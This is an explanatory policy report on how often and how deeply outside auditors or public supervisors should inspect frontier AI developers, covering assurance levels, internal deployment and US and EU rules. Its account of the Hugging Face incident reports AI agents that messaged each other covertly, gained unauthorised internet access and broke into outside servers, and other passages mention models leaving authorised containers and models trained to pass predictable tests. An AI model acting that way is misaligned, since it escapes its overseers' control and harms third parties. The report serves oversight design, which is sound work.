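# Continuous oversight or periodic audits of AI developers: how often and how deeply to inspect

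## What oversight of an AI developer consists of

Oversight of an AI developer means that people outside the company check how it builds, secures, tests and uses its models. This report covers frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. Until recently, outsiders mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release, if they saw it at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

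People who disagree about how much oversight AI developers need often mean different things by "oversight". They may mean how often someone checks, how deep the check goes, who does it, or what that person can do about a bad result. These can vary independently. Software that sends test questions to a public chatbot every hour gives frequent but shallow oversight, while a team that spends one week a year in a company's internal logs gives infrequent but deep oversight. An official might also have the right to see everything a company does but no power to stop any of it.

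### Audits, evaluations and supervision

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. An audit draws on both and ends in a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

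They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead people about its developer. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, and the auditor may have seen only the best behaved. An engineer can make an unchanged model riskier by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. A company may also secure its public product well but keep the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would want to copy, on poorly guarded servers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

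Public officials carry out supervision, which is more open-ended than an audit. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces the idea to banking and says it combines strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. An auditor measures a company against an existing standard, while supervisors can read internal risk assessments, observe meetings, question employees at any level and then make requests that no existing standard covers. The drawback is that a company may not know in advance what will satisfy them.

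### How often

Charnock and colleagues set out the possible timings of an outside check, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- **One-off.** The developer and the evaluator agree on a single review. This is easy to arrange and suits a trial of new methods, but a developer may be readier to agree when it expects a good result.
- **Periodic.** Reviews follow a fixed schedule, for instance every three months. Evaluators can compare results over time and see whether the company mended earlier faults. The company also knows the date and can prepare for it.
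- **Event-triggered.** A review starts when something defined in advance happens, such as a jump in capability, a change in what models have permission to do, or a serious incident. Scrutiny then arrives when the risk has changed. Most such events are visible only from inside, however, so evaluators depend on the company to report them.
- **Unannounced.** The company knows that a visit may come within some period but not when. Visitors have a better chance of seeing ordinary working conditions, though vetting, secure laptops and staff time are hard to arrange without notice.
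- **Continuous.** Overseers have standing access, with no gaps between reviews. In practice this usually means light routine monitoring with deeper examinations added. It takes more staff on both sides, and long acquaintance may blunt the evaluators' independence.

These timings combine easily, and even committed advocates of auditing do not defend yearly visits alone. Brundage and colleagues would time each kind of oversight by how quickly its subject changes: a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviews triggered by training runs, releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of a model's day-to-day behaviour and settings. They would also have audit findings expire once the conditions behind them no longer held, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

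### How deep

Depth is how much an overseer can see and do. At the shallow end, an evaluator with black-box access sends requests to a model through an API, the interface that outside software uses, and reads the responses. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's internals, including its weights. Grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

None of this reveals much about the company developing the model. For that, evaluators need documents, including incident logs, records of who approved a release, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They also need to talk to staff, since the people who run a safety system often know things that nobody has written down. The deepest access is to live internal systems, where evaluators can test whether the company's monitoring software detects bad behaviour and whether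 a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running a model's actions) is actually sealed.

Documents may overstate how well a safeguard works, employees may hold back in front of outsiders, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend combining all three sources in most assessments, so that evaluators can check one against another.

### Four levels of assurance

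The time and access an auditor has limit how much confidence an audit can give. Brundage and colleagues use these limits to define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time span | Access | Confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a limited set of internal information about it | Limited: finds glaring problems, but takes the company's word for much |
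| AAL-2 | Several months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents and decision records; interviews across departments; some continuous monitoring | Moderate: finds negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but not sustained concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | High: finds most concealment, but not highly sophisticated deception |
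| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Very high: meant to hold against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best available. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that have, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the leader.

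When they wrote, in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable at once and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in the protection of trade secrets. For AAL-3 and AAL-4 they offered early and late 2027 as possibilities, both uncertain. Those dates may be hopeful. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

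### Who checks, and with what power

The scale measures how far to believe an audit. It doesn't cover what happens after a bad one, or whether the audit takes place at all. Much outside testing still depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same month, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not answered a question about how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. A letter from a member of Congress does not alone oblige the company to answer.

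Supervisors in Wills's sense would have more options. They could start with informal guidance, then require changes to a system or delay its launch, and in an extreme case revoke a developer's licence. The power to halt work needs its own rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists several: rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, an emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a right to a fast appeal. It also proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to act, on the ground that the most familiar failure in banking is not using the powers available.

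### Models that never leave the company

For most products, a sale triggers the check. Frontier AI fits this pattern badly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past development and doing real work, but no customer uses it.

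Such a system can be riskier than the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code, write experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders also see few signs of it, because there are no user complaints, press reviews or independent researchers trying it out. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to know what to ask for, but only regulation would get them that information.

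The laws and bills they examined, as of January 2026, partly address the problem. California and New York both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries, but neither defines which changes to a system require an update between summaries. European Union rules require a developer to reassess a model after a material change, but largely let the developer decide what is material. A proposed United States federal law would have applied its enforcement powers only to systems released outside the company. Checks tied to release miss internal models, and a scheduled check may examine a version that changes by the following week.

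### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a model of this kind caused serious trouble. In May and June OpenAI had begun training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) in these training runs began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and gained internet access on 26 May, both without the company's authorisation. One internal team saw some of this in late May.

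On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation then running did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The managers responsible had not understood what the agents were doing.

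On 10 and 11 July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and datasets. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found the agents through its own monitoring only on 19 July, nine days after the intrusion began. Its investigators linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part the next day.

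OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its safeguards. It also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. The agents had reached other companies' environments too, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs, but OpenAI's own customer data was not affected. Charnock and colleagues note that models at Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during internal testing.

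Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, naming the incident as an example, although their draft predated its disclosure. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty excludes events that occur during structured testing, which is when this incident occurred.

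Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a final model before release could not have caught the problem. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timeline supports it on this point, since the model chiefly responsible was never due for release. It is less clear that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's own staff had received an alert two weeks earlier and let the work continue. An evaluator would have had to interpret the alert differently and then persuade or compel someone to stop the work.

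### Four positions

Supporters of scheduled audits want independent bodies to check each developer against a stated standard at fixed intervals and after major changes. Supporters of continuous supervision want public officials to be able to demand information at any time and intervene when they judge it necessary. Others would place outside evaluators permanently inside the company with an employee's access. Anthropic has begun such an arrangement with a team from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Advocates of light or stage-based review want only a few checks, tied to events such as a release or the crossing of a capability threshold, so that oversight does not slow useful work more than the risk warrants.

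## The case for scheduled independent audits

Supporters of scheduled audits model them on financial audits. Few investors ever see the books of the companies they invest in, but an outside accountant examines those books every year against published rules and signs the result. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition calls for the same approach to AI safety. It points out that auditors risk their own reputations on their findings, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did when it approved Enron's books and later collapsed.

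Earlier AI laws relied mainly on disclosure. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), notes that California, New York and the European Union generally require developers to assess their own risks and publish what they find. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

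### Why a schedule appeals

A company can budget for a scheduled audit in a way it can't for a supervisor who may ask for anything at any time, because it knows about the expense a year ahead. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit, the lowest of their four levels, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They estimate that arrangements with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year, and they consider all these figures very uncertain. Still, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that Illinois covers.

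Regular audits also let people compare results across companies and over time. If several developers undergo the same audit, insurers, customers and governments can tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful. Auditors who work with more than one developer can also spread good practice between them. But all of this depends on shared criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a set that is both detailed and widely accepted.

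Another advantage of scheduled audits is that auditors who leave when the work is done have less chance to grow close to the people they are judging. Brundage and colleagues would reinforce this by banning lead auditors from holding shares in the company, requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and limiting how much an audit firm earns from any one client. The income limit would be hard to meet, because other fields often set it at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees and an auditor of frontier developers has only a handful of possible clients. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also remains dependent on it after the audit ends, since the auditor may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues consider this serious enough that they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

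A schedule is also easy to enforce. A prosecutor can check whether a company hired its auditor this year and does not have to argue about what a reasonable supervisor would have wanted.

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to audit it, and many of them own shares in the companies they would be checking. With scheduled audits, a specialist in biological weapons risk could work on one developer's audit in the spring and another's in the autumn, whereas a permanent post would take up the whole year. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They would leave most auditing to private bodies under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep such experts, and partly to avoid giving any single institution all the power over AI oversight.

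The reduction in the number of experts needed may be smaller at first. The Illinois duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies, so several companies may seek the same specialists at once.

### One audit, step by step

Two federal proposals go further than the Illinois law. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In July they followed it with a bill devoted to frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Nobody has yet carried out an audit under any of these three texts, but together with the procedure that Brundage and colleagues propose, they show fairly clearly how one would run.

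The company starts by hiring an auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it may choose any competent outsider with access to experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois does not license these auditors, but the federal proposals would create licensed ones, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would submit a plan to the Department of Commerce describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that a company had corrected its faults. An IVO would lose its licence if, for example, it became dependent on the AI industry or its methods became obsolete.

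**Scope.** The auditor and the company then agree which risks, systems and period the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to address deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. SB 315 covers only catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor should be free to widen the agreed scope when something unexpected turns up. Otherwise a company could pass a narrow audit while its worst problem lay outside it.

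Suppose a company has a rule that no model may go to customers until the safety team approves it. An auditor can read the rule, examine the records of several past launches, and ask engineers and safety staff what happened. It can repeat some of the company's tests to check the scores, and check that the tested model is the one customers are using. To protect secrets, the company may insist that the auditor work on its premises, and Illinois also lets it restrict note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor's test questions kept secret from the company, which could otherwise train its models to pass them.

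The texts differ in how much access an auditor could insist on. Illinois gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews or live systems. The FRONTIER Act names staff and systems as well as records. An auditor limited to documents could confirm that the safety team had signed a form but could not tell whether anyone had pressured it to sign.

The auditor reaches findings by comparing the evidence with the criteria and deciding how much each gap matters. An Illinois audit report must describe whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues would also have the report state the level of assurance and list anything the auditor did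 not examine, with the reason. They would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withheld evidence without good cause.

**The company's reply.** Under the procedure Brundage and colleagues propose, the company sees draft findings and may correct errors or supply missing context before the report is final. This is fair, since an outsider can easily misread an internal record, but it also lets the company press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the company's objections and the auditor's answers on file, and send unresolved disputes to someone independent, such as an arbitrator. The FRONTIER Act would have the IVO deliver its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct the faults, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether those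 corrections are enough.

In Illinois the company has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report on its website. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what sort of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the law does not entitle them to the full report on request. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could demand an IVO's full report and its supporting evidence, and could rule on whether the company had blacked out too much of the public version.

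SB 315 sets no deadline for acting on an auditor's recommendations, so the next scheduled check is the following year's audit. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report to the government within 30 days of receiving the IVO's assessment and include the IVO's opinion of the company's plans. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. If an IVO concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. To reach that conclusion, it would have to keep monitoring the company between reports, so the bill's "assessment" would involve more continuous oversight than a yearly visit.

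### What the rules require

The table compares the American texts with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The American texts all concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois modeled much of its law on California's SB 53, which passed in 2025.

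| Rule | Who is covered | Interval | Access for outsiders | Publication | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Independent audit every year; company's own summary of internal-use risk every three months by default | All materials reasonably necessary | Redacted audit report within 30 days | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
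| Great American AI Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | IVO audit every six months | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Report goes to the government; no duty to publish it | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Compliance audit every year | Materials, records, staff and systems | Redacted audit report within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026 and sent to committee |
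| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO report at least every six months | As for large developers, with ongoing monitoring | Both reports, redacted, within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026 and sent to committee |
| California SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Company's own summary of internal-use risk every three months by default | No audit required | Safety framework is public; summaries go to the state | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
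| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Review of the safety framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models updated every six months | External evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries where necessary | Fines under the AI Act, not the Code | Voluntary; published July 2025 |

The shortest intervals in the table involve the least outside checking. The three-monthly summaries in California and Illinois come from the company itself, which can also propose a different "reasonable schedule". The European intervals likewise govern how often a company must review and update its own documents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence while knowledge is still poor. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain some means of verifying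 that evidence. But they conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

Illinois has the stronger check as written, but its audits will be slow to start. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 but the audit duty starts a year later. SB 315 requires a company to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the public may have to wait until well into 2028 for a first report.

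The penalty is also modest. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A company might therefore see little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit, although it would also have to consider its reputation and the larger fines for later violations. Under the federal texts, each day of non-compliance would be a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

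The same two members of Congress put forward both federal texts, but the audit requirements differ. The June draft would have required every developer with annual revenue above $500 million to have the same IVO audit every six months. That audit would have covered both whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs. Large developers would need only the annual compliance audit, which an unlicensed auditor could carry out. Very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate, including for models they used only internally. The IVO could report more often than every six months if the risks warranted it.

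Even the June draft allowed for cases where a fixed interval would not be enough. It required officials to write criteria for deciding when a large developer needed more frequent audits or "continuous ongoing oversight". The drafting was unfinished in places, with one clause requiring audits every six months and another letting officials demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months". The audit provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

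A federal law might displace Illinois's audit requirement before any audit takes place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in this area, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

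### California starts with the auditors

California instead began with the auditing profession in 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups to establish standards and procedures for IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

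Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. A California company's duties under SB 53 are to publish, report and summarise. The two laws would matter more if California later added an audit duty, or if customers and insurers began to ask for audits.

This order has some merit, because a state that requires audits before it has defined a competent auditor may get a market in hastily issued certificates. Illinois lets the company decide who has the "demonstrated competence" its law requires, at least until someone challenges the choice. But if a state sets up a register without requiring audits, few auditors may join, because no developer has to hire them. The FRONTIER Act tries to solve the problem by starting the time limit for IVO assessments only once the government has licensed an IVO with the capacity to do them. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has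 asked a commission to recommend how the state might license IVOs, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

### Who supports audits, and why

The idea has support in both parties. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Edly-Allen argued that the state should put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that many industries acquired strict outside checks only after people had died.

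OpenAI also backs audits. Brundage and colleagues see several reasons for a developer to want them. An audit can find a fault before it becomes an expensive incident. It can reassure businesses and government agencies that hesitate to buy AI systems they can't examine, and it may serve as evidence in court that the company took reasonable care. Requiring audits of every developer also protects careful ones from rivals who would save money by skipping the work. If only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

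Some of these supporters could gain business from an audit requirement, since several contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems. Their estimates of what audits can achieve, and how soon, therefore call for some caution, although this interest doesn't make their arguments wrong and the paper openly discusses failures in financial auditing.

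The comparison with accountancy also needs qualifying. Arthur Andersen's collapse should make other auditors careful, but both federal texts would shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Perhaps no firm would accept the work without this protection, because a single claim could bankrupt it. But a protected IVO that carelessly missed a fatal flaw would risk its licence and reputation, not its assets.

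### Checking promises or checking safety

An audit of compliance may show only whether a company has broken its own rules. Under SB 315, each company writes its own safety framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but the company decides when a capability becomes dangerous and which precautions to take. A developer with undemanding rules could pass every year. It would also have a reason to write vague rules, because an auditor can more easily catch violations of precise ones.

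Supporters can reply that checking promises is still very useful. Outsiders have had little way to tell whether a developer follows its own policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to catch a developer that reports only its favourable test results. The framework is also public, and a company that materially changes it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can see whether it has lowered its standards. An Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which goes beyond checking documents against a list.

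Their more ambitious answer is to measure the company against standards it did not write. Brundage and colleagues would use the law and industry best practice, and they want auditors to choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's. The FRONTIER Act would put part of this into law. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for every framework, and IVOs would judge whether very large developers' precautions were adequate.

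This answers the objection in principle, but it requires a standard for what counts as adequate. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable precautions as those that ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. An IVO would have to weigh faster medical research, say, against a small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon. Existing guidance offers limited help. The Transparency Coalition describes the 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, and companies are free to ignore it.

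Two competent IVOs could examine the same developer and disagree. The bill makes this more likely by letting each applicant propose its own tests and measures, within minimum requirements that the Department of Commerce would have to write. Those requirements would need to be quite specific to make results comparable across developers. A compliance audit avoids much of this difficulty because it checks only whether a company follows its own framework, but a company can then pass with a framework that permits too much.

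## The case for continuous supervision by a public authority

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and nobody has yet settled how safe a frontier developer has to be. Wills argues that this kind of uncertainty calls for officials who can use their judgement. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then ask a company for whatever they thought relevant and decide how to respond to what they found.

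Wills expects supervisors to start with regular reports on a company's activities, safety measures and test results, and to pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could use their stronger powers, which in the full proposal include undoing a deployment. Supervisors might also stagger releases so that institutions essential to public safety have time to adapt.

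Wills favors giving officials so much discretion mainly because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Many of the worst risks are also still speculative, and a government may not want to restrict useful work because of them. Supervision lets the government learn what companies are doing internally, including capability gains they have not announced, and tighten its control quickly if the danger turns out to be real. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because those that volunteer information can expect lighter treatment.

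In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only for industries that meet three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The first is probably the hardest to establish, since there are rival proposals. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. But a reckless developer could decline to take part, and this protection gives developers little incentive to be careful with a model that no customers use.

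### Continuous attention and a dedicated team

Officials could hold all these powers and still visit only once a year, so a fuller version of the proposal adds continuous attention from a team that focuses on one company. The team gets to know the company's systems, habits and decision-makers. Because both sides know they will meet again next month, the company has a reason to answer honestly and the supervisors have a reason to keep their requests sensible.

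*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most detailed plan of this kind for the United States. It would give each developer a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. In *The Frontier Scenario*, the group's fictional account of how the plan might work, examiners follow a company closely enough to notice when a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two. An annual auditor might learn only that the company had completed the evaluation.

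The fictional examiners work inside the company, but supervisors don't need a permanent desk there. Most of what an AI supervisor wants to see is on a computer, whereas nuclear inspectors need to be near the machinery. Bank supervisors already do more of their work off site. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, report that the New York Fed began moving its teams out of the banks once remote access had improved, partly to foster the teams' independence. The teams assigned to the largest firms spent about 55 per cent of their hours on site in 2014, down from roughly 90 per cent over the previous ten years.

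An AI supervisor would still need to do some work on the company's premises. Examining a model's weights is safer there, because a copy on a government computer would give thieves a second target.

### What supervisors would look at

Supervision can be continuous without examining everything all the time. Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervision at the New York Fed consisted of routine monitoring, supplemented by closer looks at particular concerns and by formal examinations. An AI supervisor could work in much the same way.

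Large banks send their supervisors routine reports, at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that AI developers report every three months on how far they have automated their own research, and again within four business days of a material change. The reports would include the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work and the share of the resulting output that a human examines. Supervisors could also receive incident logs and safety test results. They could not study all of this material in detail. Bank supervisors can't either, so they mainly look for what has changed since the last report.

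**Automated alerts.** Software can monitor more data than people can read, as it already does for trades in American securities. At an AI developer, it could flag an unexplained jump in computing use or an agent that reaches the internet from a sandbox meant to be sealed. During the Hugging Face incident, such monitoring could have sent the 27 June warning to a supervisor with the power to stop the tests, though the supervisor might have misjudged it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did. Automated monitoring also depends on standardised data, so it tends to miss problems that nobody anticipated.

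**Meetings** can reach some of these. Supervisors would talk regularly to people at every level, from the board to the engineers. Bank supervisors often put the same question to several people, since conflicting answers can point to a problem. They also ask managers how they "get comfortable" with a decision. An AI supervisor might ask who agreed to give an internal model access to more of the company's code, and what evidence that person had seen.

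A supervisor who hears something odd in a meeting can follow it up without waiting for the next review. The supervisor might ask for a model's written reasoning during a particular test, or for the messages in which someone approved an exception to a safety rule. A company can tidy up the records it knows an auditor will want, but doing so for every record it holds would be harder.

In a **deep examination**, supervisors test one subject thoroughly. They might repeat an evaluation that gave a surprising result, or test a helpful-only version of a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards. They could also examine one subject, such as protection against the theft of weights, at every developer at once to find out which company is furthest behind.

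Americans for Responsible Innovation describes one such examination in its fictional account. The company gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally, and government specialists then have 30 days to test it. The company's own tests had put the model just below a danger threshold for cyberattacks, but the specialists, using better tools, find that it exceeds the threshold. The lead examiner sends the findings in a letter, and the company has seven days to reply with a plan. In the meantime, the company stops using the model internally because its own safety framework requires it. The account shows clearly how the parts should fit together, but the company cooperates throughout, which a real one might not.

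### Does AI meet the conditions?

Nuclear power and banking are the main examples of the few industries supervised this intensively. One argument for extending this supervision to AI rests on traits that companies in those two industries share: they have reasons to game predictable checks, they are complex, they can get into trouble quickly, their accidents do great damage, and there are few enough of them to watch closely. The argument holds only to the extent that AI developers share each of these traits.

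There is some evidence of gaming by developers. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. The group is campaigning for binding standards, and a company that weakens a voluntary promise has not necessarily deceived an inspector. Still, this record suggests that developers will loosen rules that get in their way. They also have a great deal of money at stake, and they can train a model to pass any test they can predict.

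Complexity is easier to establish. These are large companies, and even the people who make their main product understand it poorly. OpenAI's managers did not understand what their agents were doing in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. But complexity would also hinder supervisors, who would have fewer people to study the same systems.

The pace of AI development is probably the clearest reason for continuous supervision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs that AI is speeding up AI development. If that continues, a model could change considerably between scheduled reviews, and much of that change would happen before any release.

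The stakes are harder to judge. Ziosi and colleagues note that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are serious, but none has done damage on the scale of a banking crisis. The comparison with nuclear power and finance holds only if AI could cause harm on that scale. Many researchers think it could, and proof might not come until a disaster happens, but the evidence so far is mostly forecasts.

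Few companies would need supervision for now, at least in the United States. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. The group expects only a handful of firms to qualify. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that computing thresholds cover the wrong developers. A small model can inherit much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, so two equally capable models may face different rules.

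National borders also limit what a supervisor can do. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which makes the models difficult to control. Even if close supervision of a few American companies worked well, it could therefore leave much of the risk unaddressed.

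On balance, AI meets the conditions of complexity and speed, and meets the others with reservations. Even a good match would not show that AI should be strictly supervised, because strict supervision in other industries may not be justified either. Nuclear regulation, for example, may be stricter than its costs and benefits warrant because nuclear accidents are dramatic and frighten voters.

### No agreed measure of risk

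Bank supervisors can ask for a firm's "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose over a given period at a chosen probability. Nuclear regulators can ask how often a reactor of a given design is likely to suffer core damage. No comparable number exists for a frontier model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), a sceptical survey of American proposals, discusses a rule requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. Lorica finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

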